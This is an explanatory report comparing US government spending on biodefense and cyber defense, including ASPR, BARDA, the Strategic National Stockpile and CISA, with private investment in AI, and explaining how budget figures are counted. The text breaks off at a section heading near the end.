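# Public spending on biodefense and cyber defense compared with investment in AI

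## Why defensive budgets are compared with AI investment

Biodefense is work to prevent, detect, prepare for and respond to biological harm, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. Cyber defense is work to protect computer systems from attack and restore them afterwards. Governments pay for much of both. Companies pay for most of the growth in what artificial intelligence (AI) can do, and they spend far more. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft put more than $210 billion into data centers, chips and other long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026, and expect to spend $720–740 billion for the year (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), which buys vaccines and drugs for US health emergencies, had $3.7 billion for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026 (ASPR operating plan, 2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure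 Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian agency for US cyber defense, had $2.6 billion (Federal News Network, *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service*, 2026).

People compare these figures because they worry that publicly funded defenses may not keep pace if AI makes attacks cheaper and the capability spreads from a few leading companies to almost anyone who wants it. The figures give only a sense of scale, since they include some company spending unrelated to AI and omit defense spending by other agencies. There is also no obvious reason the two sums should match, because data centers and vaccine stockpiles serve different purposes.

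### How AI could help attackers and defenders

The main obstacle to a biological attack has been expertise. Few people have the knowledge and practical skill to make a dangerous pathogen, and the fear is that an AI system could teach people who lack them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped to guide, records that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. This does not show that the models do provide such help.

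The evidence from computing is more direct. AI can quickly search code for flaws that attackers could exploit, and it can write deceptive messages that trick employees into giving up passwords. Bengio and colleagues report that, according to security analyses by AI companies, criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in real operations. Governments could do serious damage without AI. State-level attacks, for example, have cut off electricity in Ukrainian cities. AI might enable similar attacks by small groups that fear retaliation less than states do.

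Defenders can use many of the same AI abilities as attackers. A system that finds software flaws for a thief can also help the software's owner find and repair them. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for undiscovered flaws, reportedly stopped an attempt to exploit one in 2025. AI may also help programmers convert old, vulnerable code into safer forms. In biology, it could speed up the development of medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs, diagnostic tests and devices for health emergencies) and help health agencies detect outbreaks sooner.

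It is unsettled whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. Researchers discuss this as the offense-defense balance, meaning how much a defender must spend to offset a given effort by an attacker. Bengio and colleagues call the balance uncertain, and cite one study that finds offense already favored in biosecurity and suggests AI may increase that advantage. Defenders also face more practical delays than attackers. An attacker can use a newly found software flaw at once, but a defender benefits only after someone writes a fix and the owners of the affected machines install it. A promising vaccine design still needs trials, a factory and people to give the injections. AI may shorten some of these steps, but they still need funding, and governments pay for many of them.

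### Why the market does not pay for enough defense

Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can stop people who haven't paid from using it. Early warning of an epidemic nearly fits this definition. Once a laboratory identifies a new virus and publishes the finding, every country can act on it, including those that contributed nothing to the laboratory.

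Most defenses are only partly public goods. A bank that hires security staff mainly protects itself, but it also spares other firms the attacks that criminals would have launched from its machines, and it cannot charge those firms for that benefit. A vaccine protects both the person who takes it and the people whom that person would have infected. Buyers have reason to pay for their own protection but little reason to pay for other people's, so total spending tends to be too low.

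Bengio and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI. The benefits of resilience are diffuse, which can lead individual organizations to underinvest, and AI developers bear only some of the potential cost of the risks their systems create. Governments can pay for defense themselves or give others more incentive to invest in it, for example with tax credits, legal liability for harm, or an advance promise to buy a product that nobody has yet developed. The public-good argument supports some government role but does not show how large the budget should be.

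### Adaptation, and who supports it

The purpose of this spending is what *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls societal adaptation, defined as lowering the harm expected from "a given level of diffusion of a given AI capability". This definition takes as fixed both what AI systems can do and who can get hold of them.

The definition rests on a chain of five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the initial harm leads to wider damage. Rules about which models companies may build or release affect the first two steps. Adaptation affects the other three, through what Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance, defense and remedy. For example, international agreements to track and prosecute attackers might deter an attack on a power grid (avoidance). Grid operators can make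 an attack more likely to fail by finding and patching flaws in their systems (defense). If the attack succeeds, hospitals with backup power can keep working while engineers follow a rehearsed plan to restart the grid (remedy).

The same scheme applies to biology. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can hinder attackers by screening orders for dangerous sequences. Early detection and quarantine limit the spread of a disease, and stockpiled drugs reduce the number of deaths. Much of ASPR's budget pays for measures near the end of the chain. Its operating plan for fiscal 2026 includes $1 billion for the Strategic National Stockpile of medical supplies and $240 million for a program that helps hospitals prepare.

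Bernardi and colleagues take the idea from climate policy, where cutting emissions is mitigation and preparing for a hotter world is adaptation. They cite an estimate by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that adaptation receives 27 percent of climate finance. The estimate shows that another field tracks both kinds of spending, though it is not a target for AI.

People who disagree sharply about restricting AI can still agree on paying for adaptation. Those who favor restriction have reason to expect that some dangerous capability will spread anyway, because training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper, users can strip out safeguards, and thieves can steal models. Supporters of open release, in which a developer publishes a model's trained parameters for anyone to download and run, have reason to want defenses that make openness safer, because without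 them the main way to avoid unacceptable harm is to limit openness.

The computing needed to train GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. As training gets cheaper, a rule that covers a handful of developers one year may have to cover hundreds of small ones a few years later. Restriction also has a drawback, since a model that refuses to discuss virology is less useful to students and to scientists working on cures.

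Some developers already combine access restrictions with stronger societal defenses. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) bases its strategy against misuse on keeping dangerous capabilities out of the hands of bad actors. It also lists "societal readiness mitigations", such as using AI to patch critical infrastructure rapidly, so that an attacker who gets access still fails to cause severe harm.

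Agreement on defensive spending probably doesn't extend to whether AI companies should publish their models. Someone who favors restrictions may want defenses in case the restrictions fail, while someone who favors openness may see defenses as a reason not to impose restrictions.

Bengio and colleagues define resilience as the ability of societal systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. They describe current efforts to build resilience to AI as uneven and largely untested. Procedures for responding to cyber incidents are relatively mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage. For most measures, the researchers found little concrete evidence of effectiveness where AI is involved. Defensive budgets therefore measure effort, and protection may not increase in proportion to spending.

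They also found that known funding for resilience is small beside investment in AI. The UK's AI Security Institute, for instance, awarded grants worth up to £4 million in total for projects to safeguard societal systems. The largest item they mention is a $25 billion pledge by the OpenAI Foundation, but AI resilience is only one of the causes it covers. Nearly all their examples are new funding with AI in its title. Agencies such as ASPR and CISA do much of the same work under older names and with far more money, so an estimate of what society spends on defense has to include ordinary government budgets.

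### How to read a budget figure

A program can have several correct budget figures for the same year. The US federal fiscal year begins on October 1 and is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 began on October 1, 2026. Early in each calendar year, the president sends Congress a budget request for the next fiscal year. The request can influence Congress but does not bind it (Saturno, 2023, *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process*). An enacted appropriation is the amount Congress has provided by law.

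Proposed and enacted budgets can differ widely. For fiscal 2026, the administration proposed cutting CISA by roughly $500 million, and Congress settled on a cut of about $300 million. Whether a request counts as an increase or a cut can also depend on the baseline. The fiscal 2027 request for CISA is $2.49 billion, which is 4.6 percent more than the administration requested a year earlier but 13.4 percent less than the agency's fiscal 2025 level, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026).

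Congress often misses the October deadline for passing spending bills. It can then pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that generally keeps agencies running at existing funding levels. If it passes neither a regular appropriation nor a stopgap, the affected agencies must suspend nonessential work. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that at the end of November 2026 Congress had still not finished the twelve spending bills for fiscal 2027, and that the stopgap then in force was due to expire on December 11. President Trump signed the last of the fiscal 2026 bills, which funds CISA, on April 30, 2026, seven months into the fiscal year (Federal Budget IQ, *FY26 Spending Laws Finally Complete*).

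Even an enacted appropriation only permits an agency to spend money. The agency must then obligate the money, meaning commit it, usually by signing a contract or awarding a grant. The outlay comes later, when the Treasury pays the bill. A 2025 law gave the Federal Emergency Management Agency $12.88 billion for grant programs, and by the end of April 2026 the agency had obligated $875 million, about 7 percent. Agencies do not always spend everything Congress appropriates. The White House budget office asserted that it could spend considerably less in fiscal 2025 than Congress had appropriated, and related disputes were still in the courts in 2026.

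Requests, appropriations and outlays can give very different figures for the same program. Suppose that in February 2027 the president requests $100 million for fiscal 2028 to create a stockpile of a new antiviral drug. Congress has not passed a spending bill by October, so it passes a continuing resolution, which funds programs at their existing levels. The stockpile is new, so it gets nothing. In March 2028 Congress enacts $80 million. The agency invites bids and signs a contract for the full amount that September. The manufacturer delivers the first batch in December 2028 and the rest the following summer, more than two years after the president's request. The Treasury pays $30 million for the first delivery and $50 million for the second. Spending on the stockpile in fiscal 2028 is therefore $100 million measured by the request, $80 million by the appropriation and zero by outlays, because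 both payments fall in fiscal 2029.

Budget tables also separate discretionary from mandatory funding. Congress sets discretionary funding through appropriations acts, normally every year, and the ASPR and CISA figures above are discretionary. Other laws provide mandatory funding. Most of it goes to programs such as Social Security, which must pay everyone who qualifies, and these programs make up most federal outlays. But Congress can also use mandatory funding for a large one-time sum. The 2025 law gave the Department of Homeland Security $191 billion in mandatory funding, almost all of it available through fiscal 2029. Most of the money went to immigration and border enforcement and to the Coast Guard, and CISA, which is part of the department, received none.

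That $191 billion illustrates the last distinction, between a one-year flow and a multi-year commitment. CISA's $2.6 billion is a flow that Congress must decide on each year. Of ASPR's $308 million for pandemic influenza in fiscal 2026, however, $280 million is "no-year" money, which does not expire when the fiscal year ends. Company announcements also often cover several years. OpenAI's Stargate Project, a plan to build AI infrastructure, involves pledges of $500 billion over four years, an average of $125 billion a year. Dividing the whole $500 billion by one year of CISA's budget gives a ratio four times as high as dividing the annual average by it.

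## What governments spend on biodefense and pandemic preparedness

A vaccine or drug for a health emergency takes years to develop, so no single annual budget pays for it. In the United States, it typically passes through four budgets. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds the early research. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), a branch of ASPR, then helps a company through the expensive trials and manufacturing work. Project BioShield, a fund that BARDA manages, makes the first large purchase. Finally, the Strategic National Stockpile stores the product and has to replace it when it expires. A product can stall at any stage if the next budget doesn't have enough money for it.

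### From the laboratory to the stockpile

NIH's National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases funds much of the early research. The House spending bill would give the institute $6.6 billion in fiscal 2027, $19 million more than in 2026, according to a summary of the bill by House Appropriations Committee Democrats, *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education, and Related Agencies*. The money also supports work on HIV, asthma and allergies. A successful grant might produce a vaccine that protects monkeys from a virus. Before a hospital can use it, a company has to test it in people, learn to make every batch alike and satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

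Companies normally pay for this work because they expect sales, but in an ordinary year an anthrax treatment has almost no customers except the US government. Researchers also cannot ethically expose volunteers to anthrax or smallpox to test a product, so the FDA can accept evidence from animals that it works, together with evidence from people that it is safe. Products first stall at this stage, and BARDA exists largely to get them through it by sharing the cost and risk with companies.

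By January 2026, BARDA funding had supported 109 FDA approvals, licenses and clearances, according to ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee*. The count includes diagnostic tests, so fewer than 109 are new drugs. In fiscal 2025 BARDA beat its target of four newly licensed countermeasures but missed its target of bringing one new product to the point where the FDA could consider it for emergency use.

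Some of BARDA's projects build on earlier ones. Developers used technology from Ebola vaccines and treatments to bring candidates against two related viruses, Sudan and Marburg, into clinical trials. Health workers were then able to use experimental versions during outbreaks. ASPR plans to fund late-stage development of these products through BioShield in fiscal 2027.

BioShield helps companies mainly by promising them a buyer. Since 2007 it has supported 39 products, four short of ASPR's target for 2025. In its account of the program, ASPR says 27 of them have reached the stockpile or a manufacturer-held reserve, but in its table of results it gives the number as 34. The products include smallpox vaccines, Ebola treatments and botulism antitoxin, all of which doctors have used in recent emergencies.

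The fund covers only the 17 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that the Department of Homeland Security has formally determined to be material, so it would not cover a pathogen that nobody has seen before. BARDA has had a $10 million program for "Disease X", a placeholder name for an unknown pathogen, but the fiscal 2027 request includes no money for it. The request does keep money for treatments, tests and vaccine methods that could work against several threats, which may be a better way to prepare for an unknown one.

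Keeping the stockpile supplied is difficult because products expire and its budget is limited. It held goods worth $11.9 billion in fiscal 2025, while its annual budget, which also pays for staff and storage, is about $1 billion. Even if the whole budget went to new stock, replacing everything once would take almost twelve years, and many medicines expire sooner. A testing program run with the FDA extends the shelf life of some of them, but ASPR still plans to replace only the "highest priority" expiring products in 2027. Each product that BioShield brings into the stockpile adds to later replacement costs, yet the stockpile's budget rose by less than 4 percent between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2026.

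The US government had bought large quantities of Jynneos, a smallpox vaccine that also protects against mpox. But the New York Times reported in August 2022 that some 20 million doses had expired before that year's mpox outbreak, when the stockpile had only about 2,400 usable doses. The manufacturer has since won a license for a freeze-dried version, which should last longer.

ASPR has been looking for ways to reduce the burden of replacing expired stock. Under "vendor-managed inventory", the manufacturer stores the product and, where there is a commercial market, can sell older stock before it expires. BioShield also favors products with everyday uses. Its recent successes include two antibiotics for drug-resistant infections and a treatment for severe burns. Hospitals buy these products anyway, so the government doesn't have to sustain the market alone. A similar approach is unlikely to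 work for an anthrax antitoxin.

States have to receive, sort and distribute supplies from the federal stockpile, and in 2025 stockpile staff checked 13 of the sites where this would happen. That year ASPR also retired its 12-hour push packages, which were preassembled loads of supplies for the first hours of an emergency, and its portable medical stations, which it is offering to states. It also closed three warehouses, which freed almost $38 million in fiscal 2025 for other projects. ASPR wants states to build their own reserves so that they rely less on the federal one, but states may not pay for them.

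Influenza has a separate line in the budget, and much of that money pays for readiness. ASPR keeps contracts with vaccine makers and a year-round supply of eggs for growing the virus, so that US factories could produce 660 million doses of vaccine antigen within six months of receiving a new strain. It also stores adjuvants, which strengthen the immune response. ASPR had 162 million doses of adjuvant in fiscal 2025, but its target for 2027 is only 100 million. This capacity addresses a current threat. The H5N1 strain of bird flu has infected more than 70 people in the United States since the spring of 2022 and has spread to dairy cattle.

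### The preparedness agency's budget

The table gives ASPR's main budget lines in millions of dollars, rounded. The amounts for 2025 and 2026 come from ASPR's operating plan, and those for 2027 from ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request*. The last column counts staff salaries under the same budget lines as in 2026.

| Line | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 request, salaries put back |
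|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 1,015 | 1,050 | 654 | 760 |
| Project BioShield | 825 | 850 | 725 | 725 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 980 | 1,000 | 938 | 1,000 |
| Pandemic influenza | 315 | 308 | 308 | 308 |
| Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense | 10 | 10 | 327 | 335 |
| Management, operations and planning | 80 | 80 | 290 | 115 |
| Health Care Readiness and Recovery | 305 | 307 | 30 | 30 |
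| National Disaster Medical System | 79 | 77 | 65 | 65 |
| Smaller programs | 25 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3,635 | 3,693 | 3,337 | 3,337 |

The administration proposes cutting BARDA's funding by $290 million, or 28 percent. The budget line falls further, from $1,050 million to $654 million (38 percent), because the administration also wants to pay about $106 million in salaries from a new central management line. The apparent $62 million cut to the stockpile is entirely an accounting change. Influenza funding appears to fall between 2025 and 2026 only because the 2025 figure included $7 million for a different office in the health department.

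ASPR's budget would fall by $356 million overall. This total understates the cuts elsewhere because it includes a very large increase in the line called Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense. The rest of the budget would lose about $680 million, more than 18 percent.

Most of the increase would pay for a reserve of active pharmaceutical ingredients, the chemicals that make medicines work, and for moving more drug production to the United States. These projects have little to do with pathogens. In August 2025, President Trump ordered ASPR to fill the reserve to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, and the first part of it opened that December. A pandemic could well interrupt imports of antibiotics, and the reserve would then be valuable, but it could not supply a vaccine that has not been developed.

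Hospitals would take the biggest proportional cut. The administration would end the $240 million Hospital Preparedness Program and a smaller regional program. It would also close the Medical Reserve Corps, a network of more than 260,000 volunteers that costs the federal government $6 million a year. The National Disaster Medical System, which sends medical teams to disasters, would lose $12 million and reduce its national presence.

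ASPR's stated reasons are that federal and state preparedness work overlaps, that states should take on more of it, and that scarce money should go to the most serious threats. ASPR also notes that BARDA's targets for 2027 are the same as for 2026, including four newly licensed products. The unchanged targets are weak evidence that the cut would do no harm, because a product that reaches the FDA in 2027 depends mostly on money spent years earlier. A smaller BARDA budget could reduce the number of new products in the 2030s without affecting the 2027 results.

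### What Congress has done with the request

The administration had already made several of these proposals for fiscal 2026, when it requested $2,826 million for ASPR, with less money for BioShield and none for the Hospital Preparedness Program. Congress provided $3,693 million, $867 million more than the request and more than either the House or the Senate had first proposed. It increased BioShield's funding and kept the hospital program at $240 million. The 2027 request is therefore better evidence of what the administration wants than of what ASPR will receive.

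House Republicans have again declined to cut funding for medical countermeasures. Their bill, published by the U.S. Congress, would give BARDA $1,060 million, BioShield $880 million, the stockpile $1,060 million and pandemic influenza $313 million. All four amounts are higher than in 2026, and BARDA's is $406 million above the administration's request. House Republicans do agree with the administration on cutting hospital preparedness. The trade publication Research & Development World reports that the bill would cut $237 million from the Hospital Preparedness Program, leaving it almost nothing.

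This bill would raise ASPR's account for research, development and procurement by $105 million and cut its account for operations and emergency response by $149 million, a net decrease of $44 million. The Republican majority on the House Appropriations Committee highlights the $105 million increase for countermeasures, while the committee's Democrats highlight the $44 million decrease for ASPR. The bill would shift money from hospitals to the development and storage of countermeasures.

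The House committee approved the bill in June 2026 without Democratic support. That made its prospects on the House floor uncertain, according to *News from the Hill* (2026), a newsletter from the Association for Clinical and Translational Science. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release the text of its bill until November 16, more than six weeks after the fiscal year began. The Senate bill is larger overall, with $209.9 billion in base discretionary funding for the departments of health, labor and education and related agencies, according to the committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*. House Democrats put the House bill at $201.8 billion.

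Meanwhile, the stopgap law that expires on December 11 funds ASPR. BARDA should therefore have roughly its 2026 budget, without the cut the president proposed or the increase the House proposed, and the large increase for drug ingredients is delayed.

### Counting biodefense across the government

ASPR is only one of the agencies involved. NIH pays for research, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tracks outbreaks, the Defense Department protects troops, and the Agriculture Department watches for animal diseases that might spread to people. Congress doesn't appropriate a single sum for all of this, so to get a total, analysts have to build a crosscut, a table that adds up spending on one purpose across many agencies.

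In 2023, the White House budget office counted $12.1 billion in enacted biodefense funding for fiscal 2022, across 16 agencies. The 2026 budget of the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) equals about 30 percent of that sum. In 2022, the Biden administration asked Congress for $88.2 billion over five years to prepare for pandemics.

The hard part of a crosscut is deciding how to count programs with several purposes. The budget office assigned percentages, so if officials judged that a quarter of a program's work served biodefense, they counted a quarter of its budget. The method is sensible, but small differences of judgment have large effects when the program is big. For example, the House would give NIH's infectious disease institute $6.6 billion. Counting 25 percent of that adds $1.65 billion to the biodefense total, while counting 40 percent adds $2.64 billion.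 The $990 million difference is more than a year of funding for Project BioShield, even though the institute's budget is the same in both cases.

Estimates of biodefense spending depend on whether they include programs that also have other goals, as almost all do. Even BioShield buys treatments for burns, nerve agents and radiation sickness, which a strict count of biodefense would leave out. *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013–FY2014* (2013), by Tara Kirk Sell and Matthew Watson, reports that the US president proposed $6.69 billion for civilian biodefense in fiscal 2014. Of that, $5.86 billion, or 88 percent, was for programs that also had other goals, and $835 million was for programs devoted to biodefense alone.

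I would not read the 88 percent as waste or as padding.

A laboratory that tests for ordinary flu every winter would also be the one to detect a new virus, and the regular work keeps its staff in practice. Totals from two sources or two years are comparable only if they follow the same rule for what to count. Because of the ingredient reserve, for example, a crosscut that counted all of ASPR's Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense line would show an increase of more than $300 million in 2027, even though the administration wants to spend less on developing countermeasures that year.

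The Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington research institute, compiles its own figures, which reportedly show that US biodefense funding peaked in 2024. But ASPR's main budget lines for countermeasures (BARDA, BioShield and the stockpile) all had more money in 2026 than in 2024. If total funding did peak in 2024, the decline probably came from other agencies or from one-time funds running out.

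### Cancelled projects and lost staff

Appropriations don't show some of the most important changes since 2025, because an agency can cancel a project and spend the money on something else. In August 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it was winding down 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. Three months earlier it had cancelled awards to Moderna for an mRNA vaccine against bird flu.

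An mRNA vaccine gives the body's cells instructions for making a piece of a virus, which the immune system then learns to recognize. To target a new virus, a manufacturer changes the instructions but keeps most of the production process, which makes development faster. That is why two of the first COVID-19 vaccines supported by Operation Warp Speed, the US crash program of 2020, were mRNA vaccines.

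Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, argued that mRNA vaccines fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu, and said the money would go to safer, broader vaccines that keep working as viruses mutate. Critics, including former BARDA officials, replied that mRNA vaccines had prevented a great many deaths and that no other method is as fast against a new pathogen.

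The critics have the stronger case on preparedness, although Kennedy is right that protection against catching COVID-19 fades within months. In the first months of a pandemic, a vaccine that prevents most deaths is very valuable even if people can still catch the disease, and a broader vaccine still in development cannot replace it. In its plans for 2027, ASPR still includes vaccines built on methods that can switch quickly to a new threat, but for flu manufacturing it names the egg-based, cell-based and recombinant-protein methods that are already licensed.

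The White House also lost staff. Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy there in 2022 to coordinate the agencies, but the Trump administration left it largely unstaffed in 2025. Gerald Parker, who led biosecurity work at the National Security Council, resigned that July. The administration described its wider cuts to the council as a return to a smaller body that coordinates and leaves the work to departments. It has since rebuilt some of the biosecurity staff. These offices cost very little compared with BARDA or the stockpile, so losing them barely changes the budget total. The loss matters because a countermeasure has to pass from one agency to the next, and someone needs the authority to settle disputes when NIH, BARDA and the stockpile have different priorities.

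### Other governments and international funds

The British government's *Biological Security Strategy* of 2023 put its spending at about £1.5 billion a year, or roughly $28 per person at the exchange rates of the time. The $12.1 billion in the US crosscut comes to $36 per person. The two governments counted spending differently, so the comparison shows only that their spending per person is of a similar order.

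The European Union set up its Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA) in 2021, after member states had struggled to buy vaccines and protective equipment separately. HERA does some of the work that BARDA and the stockpile do in the United States. The EU planned to give it €6 billion for 2022 to 2027, an average of €1 billion a year. That figure excludes what national governments in Europe spend on their own health agencies and reserves.

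Two international funds cover gaps that national budgets tend to leave. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), founded in 2017, pays for vaccines against diseases that mostly threaten poorer countries or have not yet caused a large epidemic. Its plan for 2022 to 2026 called for $3.5 billion, or $700 million a year, and donors pledged just over $1.5 billion at its main fundraising summit in March 2022. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since 2022, helps low- and middle-income countries build laboratories, train health workers and detect outbreaks. It awarded $885 million to projects in 75 countries in its first two funding rounds.

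The United States also pays for health work abroad through its foreign aid budget. Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, says the committee's 2027 foreign aid bill contains $4.6 billion more for global health than the president requested. That money is for vaccines, maternal and child health, and nutrition, so only part of it would count as pandemic preparedness, however that is defined.

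Adding all these budgets together would overstate the world's spending, because CEPI and the Pandemic Fund get most of their money from governments. A British contribution to CEPI, for example, may already be in the British total. A world total should include each contribution only once, either as the government's spending or as the fund's.

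## What governments spend on cyber defense

Most of what the US government spends on cyber defense protects its own departments' computers and networks. A much smaller amount helps power companies, cities, hospitals and others outside the federal government protect theirs. The armed forces also conduct cyber operations, some to defend networks and some to attack an adversary's. News reports often combine all of this into one "cyber budget", which makes $1 billion for the Department of Veterans Affairs' own systems look like $1 billion of protection for the country.

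| Purpose | Who pays, and from which budget lines | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting civilian agencies' networks | Each department's own security spending, and CISA's monitoring of federal networks | Most of $12.5 billion (2026 estimate) |
| Protecting military networks | The Pentagon's "cybersecurity" portfolio | $8.3–9.1 billion (2026 request) |
| Helping others protect theirs | CISA's field advisers, security tests and warnings, grants to states, and small offices in other departments | No separate total |
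| Military cyber operations | Cyber Command and the armed services' cyber units | $5.4 billion (2026 request) |

### Civilian agencies

The White House Office of Management and Budget publishes a crosscut of civilian cybersecurity spending with each budget request. GovWin IQ's *Civilian Agency Cybersecurity Budgets Vary Widely in the FY 2027 Budget* (2026), an analysis for government contractors, reports that the latest total is $12.5 billion for fiscal 2026 and $12.2 billion in the 2027 request. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, would have just over $3.0 billion in 2027. Justice would have $1.3 billion, Energy and Veterans Affairs nearly $1.1 billion each, and Health and Human Services $821 million.

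The total would fall by less than 2 percent, but some departments' budgets would change much more. Justice would gain $312 million and the State Department $175 million, while Homeland Security would lose $222 million and Veterans Affairs $165 million. These figures are a poor guide to cyber defense at hospitals or water companies. Health and Human Services, for instance, has to secure the records of everyone on Medicare, but that spending does not protect a hospital's own network.

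The proposed drop is also smaller than the usual revisions. The administration originally requested $11.7 billion for 2026, and the current estimate is $800 million higher, while the estimate for 2025 has fallen by about $300 million. Comparing security spending with general computing costs is more informative. FedScoop's *Trump admin sets $75.7B topline civilian IT budget for 2027* reports that civilian spending on information technology would rise from $67.9 billion to $75.7 billion. Agencies would spend about 16 cents on security for every dollar of that spending, down from 18. The lower share could be harmless, since new systems are often easier to defend than the ones they replace.

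### The Pentagon

The Pentagon requested about $14.5 billion for "cyberspace activities" in fiscal 2025 and $15.1 billion in fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request* (2025). The 2026 request consisted of $5.4 billion for operations, $612 million for research and development, and $9.1 billion for cybersecurity, which covers encryption, weapon systems and the networks of defense contractors.

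A second Pentagon document gives a total of only $14.3 billion for 2026, according to GovWin IQ's *Defense FY 2026 IT and Cyberspace Activities Budget Highlights* (2025). The amount for operations is the same, and almost all of the difference is in cybersecurity, which gets $8.3 billion instead of $9.1 billion. The lower total leaves out money the Pentagon hoped to get from the 2025 mandatory-funding law, which probably explains the gap. Past spending is also uncertain, because the Pentagon lowered its 2024 figure by about $1 billion from one budget to the next without a public explanation.

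The cybersecurity portfolio, which makes up about 60 percent of either total, is clearly defensive. The operations portfolio mixes defense and attack. It pays for offensive work and for "hunt forward" missions, in which US teams search an ally's networks for intruders at the ally's invitation. It also includes $1.3 billion for the Cyber Mission Force, the teams that carry out many of these operations. When the force reached full strength in 2018, 68 of its 133 teams were assigned to protect networks. If half of the operations money were defensive, close to 80 percent of the whole would be. That is only a guess, because the Pentagon classifies the details.

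For fiscal 2027 the administration wants $1.5 trillion for defense, 44 percent more than in 2026, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Budget of the U.S. Government*. The 2026 cyber figures may therefore understate 2027 spending.

Little of the Pentagon's money protects civilians directly, a job that fell to CISA. Emerson Brooking, who worked on cyber policy at the Pentagon, told McKay for *Trump's CISA Cuts Leave US Infrastructure Vulnerable* (2026) that people widely and wrongly assume the military defends all US networks.

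The civilian crosscut and the Pentagon's cybersecurity portfolio total roughly $21 billion for 2026. This is a reasonable figure for federal cyber defense, though it combines an estimate with a request and omits whatever part of military operations is defensive.

### What CISA does

CISA's two main jobs are protecting civilian federal agencies and helping organizations outside the federal government protect themselves. For the agencies, it runs Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation, a program that finds the devices on their networks and flags known weaknesses, and it can order them to fix a flaw by a deadline. It generally cannot give such orders to private companies, so it offers free help instead. Its advisers visit utilities and local governments, and its testers run penetration tests, in which they try to break into an organization's systems with the owner's permission. Its CyberSentry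 program watches for intruders on the networks of infrastructure operators that volunteer.

CISA pays for the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program, a public catalog that gives each known software flaw a number so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same one. Security teams around the world depend on it. The contract to run the program was within a day of lapsing in April 2025 when CISA extended it.

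CISA also does work that has little to do with computers, including bombing prevention and school safety, so its $2.6 billion budget somewhat overstates its spending on cyber defense.

CISA's staff has shrunk faster than its budget. The agency's workforce fell by about a third, from 3,395 employees at the end of fiscal 2024 to 2,285 at the end of March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. Its funding fell by only 9 percent between fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026. Advisers who know the engineers at many local utilities take time to replace, even when there is money for software and contractors.

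The 2027 request would eliminate 867 positions and leave 2,865. A position is a job that the budget pays for, whether or not anyone holds it, so the cut need not mean more layoffs. In March, CISA had 580 fewer employees than the number of positions that would remain. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, can therefore plan to hire about 300 people while the administration proposes a smaller agency. Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*, reports that House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to examine how the departures have affected CISA's work.

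### Why one proposed cut has three sizes

Reports on the 2027 budget request put the cut to CISA at $707 million, $386 million or $361 million. CyberScoop's *Trump budget proposal would cut hundreds of millions more from CISA* suggested that the budget documents behind the highest and lowest figures might use different baselines. The baseline matters a great deal, but it probably doesn't explain all three figures.

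When the administration published its request on April 3, 2026, Congress had not yet passed a 2026 budget for Homeland Security. The Office of Management and Budget therefore used the last stopgap law, which largely continued 2025 funding, as its "2026" level. The request for $2,487 million is $386 million less than the 2025 budget of $2,873 million and $118 million less than the $2,605 million Congress enacted for 2026 on April 30.

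The $361 million figure probably covers only CISA's operations account. The request includes $420 million for procurement and $44 million for research, which leaves about $2,023 million for operations. That account had $2,383 million in 2025, so it would lose about $360 million. CyberScoop also reports that the document puts CISA's funding at slightly more than $2 billion, which fits the operations account but not the whole agency.

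The $707 million is harder to explain, because subtracting it from the 2025 budget would leave $2,166 million, $321 million less than the administration requested. It is most likely the total for programs marked for cuts, with increases elsewhere left out. Among those increases, AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, lists new money for forensics, detection and work against weapons of mass destruction.

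| Reported change | What it probably compares |
|---|---|
| −$707 million | Program cuts alone, without the increases |
| −$386 million | The whole agency in the 2027 request and in 2025 |
| −$361 million | The operations account in the 2027 request and in 2025 |
| −$118 million | The whole agency in the 2027 request and in 2026 as enacted |

The best measure of the proposed cut to CISA is $118 million compared with its current funding, or $386 million compared with 2025. Both figures slightly understate the cut to CISA's existing work, because almost all of the $44 million for research would pay for projects that the administration wants to move to CISA from an office that dealt with weapons of mass destruction.

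### The case for a smaller agency, and the reply

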